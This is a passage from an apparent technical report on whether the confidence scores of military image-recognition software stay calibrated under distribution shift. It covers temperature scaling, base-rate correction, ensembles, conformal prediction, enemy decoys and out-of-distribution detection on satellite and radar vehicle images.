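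Satellite and aerial images are closer to what the Air Force program had to recognise. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) took 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained networks, and fitted a small classifier on top of each. On clean images, the models averaged 84 percent accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.04. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, accuracy fell to 15 percent and the ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Almost every model became overconfident, and the shift was larger in those pretrained on satellite or aerial images than in those pretrained on ordinary photographs.

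A gap of 0.65 between confidence and accuracy is therefore quite possible for recognition software that works well on familiar images. Lehmann and colleagues used simulated clouds. They classified a change of sensor as a larger shift than the ones they tested, so the change in the Air Force test may have been harder for the software to handle. These results make Simpson's figures more believable but don't confirm them.

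Findings differ on whether a buyer can choose a safe model by testing it on clean images. Minderer and colleagues found that the model families that did best on ordinary everyday photographs generally also did best on unusual ones. Lehmann and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's calibration on clean images and its calibration under moderate cloud. Their result is probably the better guide for targeting software because it comes from overhead imagery. It suggests that an army would have to test calibration under the conditions it expects to meet.

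### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues also popularised a simple correction, temperature scaling. After training, developers take some labelled images that they kept aside and choose a single positive number $T$, the temperature. They then divide every logit by $T$ before applying softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the top score, and a temperature below 1 raises it. With $T = 2$, the earlier probabilities of 90, 7 and 3 percent become 68, 20 and 12. The classes stay in the same order, so the label and the accuracy don't change. Developers choose the $T$ that minimises the loss on the images they set aside. Adjusting this single number reduced the ECE of the worst network in Guo and colleagues' study from 16.5 percent to 1.3 percent.

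The method assumes that the training images, the images set aside and the images in use all come from the same distribution. Imagine that the Air Force program had raw scores of about 97 percent on oblique views and was right 90 percent of the time. Its developers would pick a temperature that brought the scores down to 90. If the raw scores stayed at about 97 percent on overhead views, the same temperature would again bring them down to 90, although the accuracy was now 25 percent. The temperature does not depend on the image, so it cannot respond to the new angle. (Nothing public says whether the Air Force used temperature scaling, but the reported numbers would fit.)

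Temperature scaling also cannot lower the top score below one divided by the number of classes, because raising $T$ moves the probabilities toward an even split. That minimum is 50 percent with two classes and 33 percent with three. Even with labelled overhead images, developers could have used temperature scaling to bring the score down to 25 percent only if the program had at least four classes.

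Experiments confirm that the correction may not carry over from clean images to corrupted ones. Lehmann and colleagues fitted temperatures on clean satellite and aerial images and found that they could not offset the damage from corruption. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar images from 0.094 to 0.016, but raised the ECE of another new model, EVA, by 0.034 on the most heavily corrupted images. EVA's scores were too low on familiar images, so the correction raised them. Uncorrected, they would have been closer to EVA's reduced accuracy on corrupted images. More elaborate corrections fitted in the same way also made EVA's calibration worse. This is one reason researchers have tried ensembles of several models and conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels.

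### When only the base rate changes

A score can also become badly wrong even when every image looks exactly like the training images. For example, Air Force analysts might test a program on 10,000 vehicles, half of them launchers. The program gives a score of 90 percent to 450 of the launchers (9 percent) and 50 of the other vehicles (1 percent). Nine in ten vehicles with that score are launchers, so the score is calibrated.

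Now the Air Force uses the same program on a road where the vehicles look the same as before, but 1 in 100 is a launcher. Among 10,000 vehicles there, 9 launchers and 99 other vehicles get a score of 90 percent. So only 9 of the 108 vehicles with that score, or about 8 percent, are launchers.

This is the arithmetic behind the town with few fighters in Wolf's example, but it also gives a way of correcting individual scores. Let $p$ be the score, $\pi_0$ the base rate in the data used for calibration and $\pi_1$ the base rate in the place of use. By Bayes' rule, the corrected score is

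$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}}{p\,\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0} + (1-p)\,\frac{1-\pi_1}{1-\pi_0}}$$

With $p = 0.9$, $\pi_0 = 0.5$ and $\pi_1 = 0.01$, the numerator is 0.018 and the denominator is 0.216, which again gives about 8 percent. The following values show what a score calibrated on data that was half targets means where targets make up a different share.

| Score on the screen | 1 in 10 are targets | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
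|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

On the road where 1 vehicle in 100 is a launcher, a reviewer who wants to be right nine times in ten should therefore look for a score of about 99.9 percent. The score can also understate the probability. If nine in ten vehicles at a known launch site are launchers, a vehicle that scores 90 percent has about a 99 percent chance of being one.

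Statisticians call this kind of change label shift or prior shift. It also occurs in medicine. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a diagnostic classifier whose results should change during an outbreak, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the same kind of correction for clinical scores. In a worked example in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), the uncorrected scores move off the diagonal of the reliability diagram, where predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, and the correction brings them almost all the way back.

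The correction requires the new base rate, which an army may not know. Software can estimate it from unlabelled data, but *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers often give overconfident probabilities, which developers need to calibrate first. The correction also assumes that launchers and other vehicles each look the same on the road as they did in the test data, which may not be true. If the viewing angle changes along with the base rate, the formula still produces a precise number, but the score it is based on is no longer valid.

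### What a reviewer would need to see

A reviewer who sees a single missile marked 90 percent could not notice either failure. Sending only low-scoring identifications to a human for closer review would not help much, because the errors in Simpson's test apparently had high scores. In experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, setting aside the least confident answers also failed to remove the confident errors.

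The most useful addition to the Air Force program might have been a plain description of where its score was valid. The screen could have read "score checked on oblique views of single missiles; this image is near-vertical". An aircraft's records normally include the sensor and the viewing angle, so the program could give this warning without recognising that an image is strange, as long as someone had written down the test conditions. If the object itself is unfamiliar, such as a new type of launcher, the records would not show it, and the reviewer would need an out-of-distribution flag.

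The screen could also show how often recent identifications with similar scores proved correct. If identifications scored at 90 percent were right 90 percent of the time, the chance of five or fewer correct out of ten would be less than 2 in 1,000. If they were right only 25 percent of the time, the chance would be about 98 percent. Checking ten identifications would therefore usually be enough to reveal a failure as large as the one Simpson described, provided they were independent of each other, which ten views of the same missile would not be. The identifications would also have to come from the current sensor and area, and be checked against other evidence, such as a second sensor or a ground report.

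The same tally would also reveal a wrong base rate, because only about one in ten identifications on the road would be right, but the reviewer could not tell from it which failure had occurred. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) offers a partial test, which is to check whether the scores still separate targets from other objects as well as they did before. A change in the base rate alone would not affect this separation. If a check of both high-scoring and low-scoring objects shows that it has got worse, something else has changed too, and correcting for the base rate is not enough.

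To notice a base-rate problem before such results come in, the reviewer needs to see the base rate that the score assumes, an estimate of the base rate in the current area, and the corrected score. The estimate can be rough. If staff think that between 1 in 200 and 1 in 50 vehicles on the road are launchers, the corrected score for a displayed 90 percent is between 4 and 16 percent. The screen should also show what the estimate is based on. Otherwise, a reviewer who has seen a report of a launcher unit nearby might treat it as a reason to believe the label, without realising that staff had already used it to set the base rate.

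## Shift experiments: which uncertainty methods stay calibrated on unfamiliar images

Researchers can reproduce the kind of failure Simpson described in controlled experiments. They train a model on one set of images, then test it on images that differ from that set by known amounts, such as images with five different thicknesses of cloud. At each level, they measure accuracy and calibration separately, because a fall in accuracy is less dangerous if the model's confidence scores fall too.

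Artificial departures, such as added blur, change one thing at a time. Natural ones, such as photographs from another region or year, are closer to what an army would meet, but they usually change several things at once, as happened in the Air Force test.

### Deep ensembles and the 2019 benchmark

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods on unfamiliar data. They trained networks on two standard collections of everyday photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and distorted the test images in 16 ways at five intensities each. They compared uncorrected networks with networks that used one of several remedies, including temperature scaling, which rescales the scores using familiar images, and deep ensembles.

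To build a deep ensemble, developers train several networks on the same data, each from different random starting values. Each network computes its own class probabilities for a new image, and the software averages them. With $M$ networks, the ensemble's probability for class $k$ is

$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}$$

On familiar images the networks mostly agree, because they all had to fit similar examples in training. On an unfamiliar image they may extrapolate differently. Suppose three networks estimate the probability that a vehicle seen from overhead is a launcher at 90, 10 and 50 percent. The ensemble averages these to 50 percent, well below the first network's 90. But if all three networks learned the same misleading shortcut, they will agree, and the average will be as wrong as any one of them.

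The table gives the calibration errors that Ovadia and colleagues measured on distorted images. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the distorted test sets exceeded. Dropout, the third method in the table, averages repeated predictions from one network, with random parts of it switched off each time.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
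|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well for mild distortions, but its error grew quickly as the distortion increased. The ensembles stayed best calibrated. Their advantage does not seem to come from size, because doubling the width of a single network did not improve its calibration on heavily distorted images. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit but needed five times as much computation per image as a single network.

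Ensembles did not always have the lowest error. When researchers scrambled some of the categories in data about clicks on online ads, the median error was 0.100 for ensembles and 0.097 for uncorrected networks. Temperature scaling raised the networks' error to 0.113.

### Natural shifts and pretrained models

Results on blurred photographs may not carry over to natural shifts. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 420 models trained on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as chest X-rays from other scanners and wildlife photographs from new locations. Models that started from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, were consistently better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch. Ensembles of three models improved calibration further, and combining the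 two approaches gave the best results overall. The 2019 finding about ensembles therefore also holds for newer models and more realistic data.

The finding about temperature scaling needs further qualification. Roschewitz and colleagues added unrelated pictures of textures to the images used to fit the temperature. About one texture for every ten ordinary images was enough to make temperature scaling as robust as a more elaborate method designed for shift. The textures belong to none of the classes, so they probably raise the temperature and lower the scores on all images. That would also explain why calibration on familiar images sometimes got worse.

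Adding the textures to ensembles often did harm. Applying temperature scaling to each network before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while applying it to the average was usually better on familiar images. This is probably because an ensemble's top score can never exceed the average of its members' top scores. If the members are already calibrated, averaging tends to make the ensemble underconfident on familiar images, so accuracy can fall somewhat before the scores become too high. For the same reason, ensembling the newer models that are already underconfident on familiar images could make the underconfidence worse.

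An army therefore can't simply pick the method with the lowest error under shift. If 95 percent of its images resemble the training data, a method tuned for the other 5 percent may lower the scores of thousands of correct identifications.

The calibration of large pretrained models also varies a lot with the subject of the images. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results on ten recognition tasks for a model that matches images to text descriptions, used without further training. The model's calibration error averaged 0.044 across the tasks and was highest, at 0.091, on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images.

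Developers can also change how they train the model. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026), which used CIFAR images, a new training method had a lower calibration error at every level of distortion than most of the methods it was compared with. This result is encouraging, but Roschewitz and colleagues found that methods designed for shift did not necessarily beat simpler ones under natural shifts.

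### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

Results on satellite and aerial images are less encouraging. Lehmann and colleagues tested their 16 encoders on four collections of these images, each with 986 to 6,300 test images. At the middle of five grades of severity, the results depended heavily on the kind of damage.

| Condition | Average accuracy | Calibration error, encoders pretrained on overhead images | Calibration error, encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs |
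|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Motion blur | 66% | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Cloud | 34% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 0.69 | 0.43 |

Temperature scaling moved the cloud figure for encoders pretrained on overhead images only from 0.400 to 0.403.

Deep ensembles helped much less than in the 2019 benchmark. Across the 15 encoders for which Lehmann and colleagues report ensembles, the average calibration error under moderate cloud fell only from about 0.33 to 0.30, and it rose for four of them. This may be because the ensembles were built differently. Ovadia and colleagues trained ten complete networks, whereas Lehmann and colleagues trained five small classifiers on top of one fixed encoder. If the encoder represents a cloudy image poorly, all five classifiers receive the same poor representation, so their predictions differ little. An army that buys one large pretrained model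 and adds an ensemble of small classifiers on top should probably expect the weaker result.

Replacing the small classifier with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that represents uncertainty about its own predictions, roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

Lehmann and colleagues also looked for why the encoders pretrained on overhead images did worse. When an image became cloudy, noisy or blurred, these encoders' internal representations of it changed less than the others' did, which could have kept the classifier's score high. Confident mistakes on strongly altered images made up 14 percent of test images for these encoders, against 6 percent for encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs. The researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis because the evidence is a correlation and one encoder, Panopticon, was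 the least overconfident even though its representations changed little.

Real changes of region, sensor and year are harder to grade. EarthShift, a 2026 benchmark that Lehmann and colleagues discuss, tested eight models on held-out places, sensors and periods, and performance fell by roughly 15 to 20 percent. Its results concern accuracy rather than calibration, as is usual in this field. Lehmann and colleagues audited 152 papers on pretrained models for satellite and aerial images and found none that reported a calibration metric.

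### Radar models trained on simulations

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud, so it avoids some of these problems. But an army may have few labelled radar images of enemy vehicles, and developers often train on simulated ones instead. For a model trained this way, even the first image of a real vehicle is a distribution shift.

The usual test is SAMPLE, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2019. It contains 1,345 pairs of simulated and measured images of ten vehicle types. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) describes a split with 806 pairs for training, viewed at 14 to 16 degrees below the horizontal, and 539 pairs for testing, viewed at 17 degrees. A developer can train on the simulated images and test on the measured ones.

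The simulations differ from the measurements mainly in the background. According to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), SAMPLE models the ground as a uniform rough surface, so its graininess and brightness differ noticeably from those of real ground. *IRASNet* (2024) makes the test harder by varying how strongly the vehicle stands out from its background in the measured images, because recognition gets worse when ground echoes obscure the vehicle.

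SAMPLE's simulated vehicles match the real ones unusually well. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* notes that SAMPLE's creators built the simulations using detailed knowledge of the real vehicles, and considers this unlikely in operations, where a tank may carry equipment that the 3D model lacks. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested a less favourable case by adding measured images of T-72 tank and BMP-2 infantry vehicle variants that did not match the simulated ones, and by not centring the vehicles in the test images. Some results fell by about 41 percent and others by 23 percent from the original test, even though three quarters of the simulated training images still matched the real vehicles.

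Such a fall in accuracy does not show how the confidence scores changed. If they fell by as much as accuracy did, a reviewer would at least know to look for other evidence. To find out, an army would need to measure calibration on images of real vehicles, and it may have simulated images because it had few real ones.

### Conformal prediction: "tank or truck"

All the methods so far produce a single label with a score. Conformal prediction instead produces a set of labels, such as "tank or truck", with a guarantee about how often the set contains the true one. Canal, Leung and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment*, call this probability the set's coverage and list measures of both coverage and set size. A reviewer needs both, because a set that includes every class always contains the true label but doesn't help identify the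 target.

Suppose an army wants 90 percent coverage. It sets aside 99 labelled images that the model did not train on. For each one, it calculates an error value, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true class. If the model gave a tank a 70 percent probability of being a tank, the error value is 0.30. The army sorts the 99 values from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as its threshold. If that value is 0.80, the software will list every class with a probability of at least 20 percent. For a new image with probabilities of 55 percent for tank, 35 for truck and 10 for launcher, it lists "tank or truck". For an image with 95 percent for tank, it lists only "tank".

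In general, with $n$ images set aside and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the value in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, and the set $C(X)$ for a new image $X$ with true label $Y$ satisfies

$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means the 99 old images and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from the same source meet this condition. The new image's error value is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the sorted list, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the first 90. The model need not be calibrated, but a poor model produces larger sets.

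"Tank or truck" may be more useful to a reviewer than "tank, 55 percent", because it shows which distinction to check. The reviewer can look for tracks or wheels.

The guarantee applies only to the average over all images, so coverage can be much lower for a rare class. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 vehicles are trucks and 100 are launchers. If the prediction sets contain the true label for 855 trucks but only 45 launchers, coverage is 90 percent overall but 45 percent for launchers. Developers can fix this by calculating a separate threshold for each class, which requires at least nine labelled examples per class for 90 percent coverage.

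Coverage also differs from the share of nominations that are correct, and a reviewer who read "90 percent coverage" as "nine in ten nominations are correct" would be badly mistaken. In a set of 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers and the rest trucks, software with 90 percent coverage for each class might give 80 launchers and 495 trucks the single label "launcher." Only 14 percent of those 575 labels would be right, and the coverage guarantee would still hold.

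### How shift breaks the guarantee

Shift breaks exchangeability, because the new images no longer come from the same source as the ones set aside. Suppose the Air Force program had used the 20 percent threshold above and had given one class a 90 percent probability on every overhead image. The other classes would have shared the remaining 10 percent, so none could have reached the threshold, and every set would have held a single label. The sets would have looked as certain as before, but coverage would have been 25 percent instead of 90.

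Weighted conformal prediction can repair some of this damage. Suppose the 100 images set aside include 80 of desert and 20 of forest, but the army now operates in an area where 80 percent of images show forest. The software counts each forest image four times and each desert image a quarter of a time, then finds the threshold from the weighted list. This restores the guarantee if the weights are right and if images of a given kind still have the same mix of true labels. However, the weighted images carry only about as much information as 31 unweighted ones. Weighting also can't correct for a move into snow if none of the images shows snow.

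Adaptive conformal prediction needs no knowledge of the new conditions, but it needs to learn the true labels. After each identification the software adjusts the miss rate it uses for the next one:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ controls the size of the adjustment. With a target of 10 percent and $\gamma = 0.05$, a miss lowers the rate by 4.5 percentage points, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by half a percentage point. If the software starts at the target, then after 1,000 identifications the actual share of misses must lie between about 8 and 12 percent, whatever the images were.

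That is a strong result, but it applies only to the average over time. The hundred or so misses could all fall in the same week, and the software might reach the target rate by listing every class on difficult days.

### When the enemy causes the shift

An army can photograph vehicles in snow, measure the software's calibration on those images and expect the result to hold next winter, because snow does not change in response to the software. But an enemy who learns which features the software looks for can alter those features, and can alter them again after the army retrains the software.

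Decoys are the hardest case for a confidence score. Suppose 100 vehicles in an area score 90 percent, and 90 of them are launchers. The enemy then sets out 200 convincing dummies that get the same score. Now only 90 of these 300 objects, or 30 percent, are launchers. Nothing in the pictures looks unfamiliar, so an ensemble's predictions will agree on the dummies. Weighting the images will not help either, because the same image is now less likely to show a launcher. If a dummy and a launcher produce identical images, no method that uses only those images can tell them apart. A reviewer would need other evidence, such as engine heat, tracks from the vehicle's movement, or a human source. The enemy may be able to imitate some of that too, for example by putting a heater in the dummy.

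A new camouflage paint pattern may differ from the images the model was trained on, and high ignorance uncertainty can then alert the analyst, as in the scenario that Tomsett and colleagues describe. A launcher disguised as an ordinary cargo truck will not look unfamiliar, so it won't trigger that warning. At first the army only misses targets. If it then retrains the software on captured examples of disguised launchers, the software may begin to nominate real cargo trucks, including those carrying flour.

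An enemy can also alter a vehicle's signature without making it resemble anything in particular, for example with metal reflectors that change its radar echo. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) studies attacks on radar recognition that the attacker tunes without measured images, so an enemy might not need the army's radar data. Two models in that study were 100 percent accurate on measured images, but that is weak evidence of how they would perform on images an enemy has chosen.

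The methods offer different protection against these changes.

| Method | Only the base rate changes | The mix of known conditions changes | The enemy deceives the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling or an ensemble | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Conformal prediction, one threshold | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Conformal prediction, one threshold per class | Holds for each class | Can fail | Can fail |
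| Weighted conformal prediction | Holds if the army knows the new base rate | Holds if the weights are right | Can fail |
| Adaptive conformal prediction | Holds on average over time if true labels arrive | The same | The same |

Only the adaptive version keeps a guarantee against an enemy, and it depends on something that is often missing in war.

### Checking calibration during a war

To measure calibration, an army has to find out what the objects really were. It will learn this for some of them, perhaps when troops reach the site of a strike, but never for others. Suppose it makes 200 nominations at about 90 percent confidence, later learns the truth about 100 of them, and finds that 90 were right. The accuracy of all 200 could be anywhere from 45 percent, if none of the other 100 were right, to 95 percent, if all of them were.

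The known half is probably not typical either. An army learns most about the objects it attacked or examined closely, which reviewers let through because they looked convincing. Objects that reviewers rejected mostly drop out of the record, although some may have been real targets. The army could avoid this bias by choosing nominations at random before review and checking them with an independent source, whatever the reviewer decides. About 140 checks would measure an accuracy near 90 percent to within about 5 percentage points. Far fewer checks would reveal a much larger failure, like the one in the Air Force test.

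Canal and colleagues argue that when a decision depends on whether a score is above a cut-off, effort can be saved by making the score accurate only near that cut-off. This is reasonable when the errors elsewhere are small. But the errors in the Air Force test apparently had scores near 90 percent, so with a cut-off of 70 percent, a check limited to scores between 65 and 75 percent would have missed the problem.

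Delayed labels cause a different problem. If true labels take two weeks to arrive and the enemy began using decoys three days ago, the record predates the decoys. Adaptive conformal prediction would keep producing small, confident sets until the first misses were reported. Checking fewer objects more often would help, but the army still cannot label an object until someone finds out what it was.

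Without labels, software can still check for changes in the images. The distribution of scores is a poor signal, since Lehmann and colleagues could not detect shift from the models' own confidence. They think a model's internal representation of each image is more promising, and point to TARDIS, a detector for satellite images that works this way. TARDIS can warn that the images have changed, but it cannot show how many of the model's labels are now wrong, and a good decoy would not trigger it.

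Any on-screen note about where a score is valid should therefore also give the date and size of the last check. It might read "90 percent; last checked 12 days ago on 60 vehicles in clear weather; decoys reported since". Intelligence staff would have to supply the part about decoys, because the software can't produce it on its own.

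## Radar vehicle recognition: warning that an object is outside the training data

Even when an army cannot learn what its software's targets really were, the software can still compare each object with its training data. In open-set recognition, researchers try to build classifiers that label a vehicle "none of these" if its type was not in the training data. They have tested this extensively on synthetic aperture radar images of vehicles.

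### The radar and the MSTAR images

An aircraft with synthetic aperture radar sends out pulses and records the echoes as it flies. Software combines the echoes from a stretch of the flight path as if one very long antenna had received them, which gives much finer detail than the real antenna could. In the resulting image, metal edges and corners often appear as bright points, and the ground behind a vehicle appears as a dark shadow. The pattern changes with the depression angle, which is how far below the horizontal the radar points. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, note that radar images are noisier and less intuitive than photographs, and that different vehicles can return similar echoes.

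*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of studies on radar target recognition still rely on MSTAR, a set of images of ten military vehicles that two US defence research bodies released in the 1990s. The vehicles include tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. At the images' resolution of 30 centimetres, a seven-metre vehicle is about 23 points long. In the standard test, researchers train a network on images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below horizontal and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks get about 99 percent right, but the vehicles sit in the centre of each image, and most of the public images come from the same grassy site.

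Some of that accuracy may come from the ground around the vehicle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blacked out the middle of every MSTAR image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames named the vehicle correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The ground is therefore enough to tell many of the vehicles apart, but this test doesn't measure how much a network trained on whole images relies on it.

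A second experiment shows that ordinary networks do rely on the background, and that it misleads them in unfamiliar scenes. Shaya used ATRNet-STAR, a newer Chinese dataset with 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scene, and tested networks on scenes missing from their training. Networks that saw whole images were right 23 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for networks that saw only the vehicle.

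To test a warning, researchers usually leave some vehicle types out of training, add them to the test images and count how many the software flags. MSTAR's backgrounds may distort this test too. If a left-out vehicle stands on ground with its own distinctive texture, the software may flag the image because of the ground. It might then miss an unfamiliar truck parked where familiar vehicles usually stand.

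### Four ways to produce a warning

Each of the main methods computes a number for every image and raises a flag when that number crosses a threshold.

The simplest method uses the confidence score. If the threshold is 70 percent, the software flags any vehicle whose most likely class scores lower than that. This needs no extra computation, but it misses every unfamiliar object that gets a high score, as the missiles in the Air Force test apparently did.

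An energy score uses the network's logits instead of its softmax probabilities. If $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$ and $T$ is a temperature, the energy is

$$E = -T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

*CITADEL* (2026), a paper on detecting radio jamming, explains that unfamiliar inputs tend to have higher energy because they do not strongly activate any class. For example, logits of 4, 1.5 and 0.5 give the same top softmax score as logits of −2, −4.5 and −5.5, but with $T = 1$ their energies are −4.1 and 1.9. A threshold of zero would therefore flag only the second set. The method fails if an unfamiliar image produces a large logit, which can happen in the ReLU networks that Hein and colleagues studied.

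Distance methods compare the new image with the training images inside the network. Just before a network computes its logits, it represents each image as a list of numbers. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, used networks with 256 numbers per image and proceeded as follows:

1. They computed the list for every reference image and scaled it to the same length.
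2. They measured the distance from each reference image to its nearest neighbour.
3. They set the threshold so that 1 percent of these distances exceeded it.
4. They flagged a new image if its distance to the nearest reference image was above the threshold.

Another version measures the distance to the average of each class. *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) describes how to compute this Mahalanobis distance. If $h$ is the new image's list of numbers, $\mu_c$ the average for class $c$ and $\Sigma$ a matrix that records how training images vary around their class averages, the distance is

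$$D(h) = \min_c \sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)}$$

The matrix gives more weight to differences in directions where the training images vary little. If images of launchers typically differ from their average by 3 units in one direction and 0.5 in another, a new image 3 units from that average is ordinary in the first direction and very unusual in the second.

The last method measures how much the networks in a deep ensemble disagree. Suppose one network gives a vehicle a 95 percent chance of being a launcher and 5 percent of being a truck, while another gives the reverse. Their average is an even split. Two networks that each gave an even split would have the same average, but they would agree with each other. Developers can separate the two cases by subtracting the average uncertainty of the individual networks from the uncertainty of their average:

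$$\text{disagreement} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p^{(m)}\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\!\left(p^{(m)}\right)$$

Here $p^{(m)}$ is the set of probabilities from network $m$, and $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The conflicting networks have a disagreement of 0.71 bits and the agreeing ones have none. High disagreement suggests ignorance uncertainty. If all the networks give the same evenly split probabilities, that suggests a poor or ambiguous image. Like averaging, this measure does not detect a misleading shortcut that all the networks share.

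### How researchers score a detector

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar object gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100 percent, and one that flags at random has 50 percent.

AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but an army has to choose one, so the false-alarm rate at 95 percent detection is more practical. Developers set the threshold so that the detector flags 95 percent of unfamiliar objects, then measure the fraction of familiar objects it also flags. *SAFE* (2022), a paper on object detection, recommends a measure of this kind, FPR95, as the better guide to performance in use.

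Papers define FPR95 in two opposite ways. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses it for the fraction of unfamiliar images that the software accepts when it is set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones. An FPR95 of 40 percent could therefore mean that 40 percent of familiar vehicles trigger a false alarm, or that 40 percent of unfamiliar vehicles go unnoticed.

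A detector with a respectable AUROC can still have a very high false-alarm rate. Suppose the warning scores of familiar and unfamiliar vehicles follow two bell curves of equal width. A detector with an AUROC of 84 percent would then flag about 59 percent of familiar vehicles when set to catch 95 percent of unfamiliar ones. It would need an AUROC of about 98 percent to catch the same share while flagging only 10 percent of familiar vehicles.

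### Easy unknowns and hard ones

Detectors do far better on objects that look nothing like a vehicle. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Inkawhich, 2023), a US Air Force Research Laboratory study, trained classifiers on seven MSTAR vehicle types and tested them on unknown objects that were increasingly similar to those types. Some classifiers were also trained with outlier exposure, which used other radar images, mostly of ships, to teach them to spread their probability evenly over the seven types when given such images. The table gives the AUROC of a top-score detector after training on 25 images of each type.

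| Unfamiliar input | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 21% | 99.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 22% | 96% |
| Simulated vehicles on roads | 68% | 97% |
| Simulated vehicles on grass | 53% | 87% |
| The three hidden MSTAR types | 82% | 84% |

The ordinary classifiers were usually more confident about noise than about real vehicles. Outlier exposure largely solved that problem, but it improved the detection of hidden vehicle types by only about two points. More training images helped to detect hidden types. With a single image of each known type, the AUROC for hidden types was 56 percent even with outlier exposure. A developer who tested only on noise or empty ground would get an excellent result but learn little about how well the classifier detects unfamiliar vehicles.

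A detector's measured performance also depends on which vehicle types are hidden during training. Lee and Kim trained a network on five MSTAR types and hid the other five, which included two tanks, a truck and a bulldozer. A detector based on correlations between the network's internal representations had an AUROC of 81 percent. When they swapped the two groups, the AUROC fell to 66 percent and the FPR95 rose from 60 to 92 percent, close to the 95 percent expected from a random detector. These networks had only a quarter of the usual training images, so both results probably understate how well the detector can perform, but the difference between them is a reason not to rely on a single test.

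A civilian truck that resembles a launcher should be harder still, and MSTAR contains no such pair. The closest evidence comes from photographs. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) tested detectors on collections that include birds and aircraft, where unknown types can look very like known ones. Methods based on a single score, including recent ones, often accepted such unknowns with high confidence, and stronger image encoders could make this worse. The paper's own method, which checks whether there is enough evidence for the particular class that the classifier named, made far fewer of these mistakes. It has not yet been shown to work on radar images of trucks and launchers.

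A detector can also flag known vehicles as unknown when it sees them under new conditions. Inkawhich found that known vehicles at a depression angle of 30 degrees scored about as low as types left out of the training data. A threshold strict enough to catch most of the left-out types would therefore also flag most known vehicles at that angle, and a looser one would miss many of the left-out types.

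Many of those flagged vehicles may have the right label. Rainey and colleagues, at US Navy and Air Force laboratories and an engineering firm, trained networks on simulated images with heavy added noise. When they removed the noise, their distance detector flagged between 48 and 92 percent of the images, depending on the network, but the networks labelled at least 91 percent of the flagged images correctly. On real images at 30 degrees, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate.

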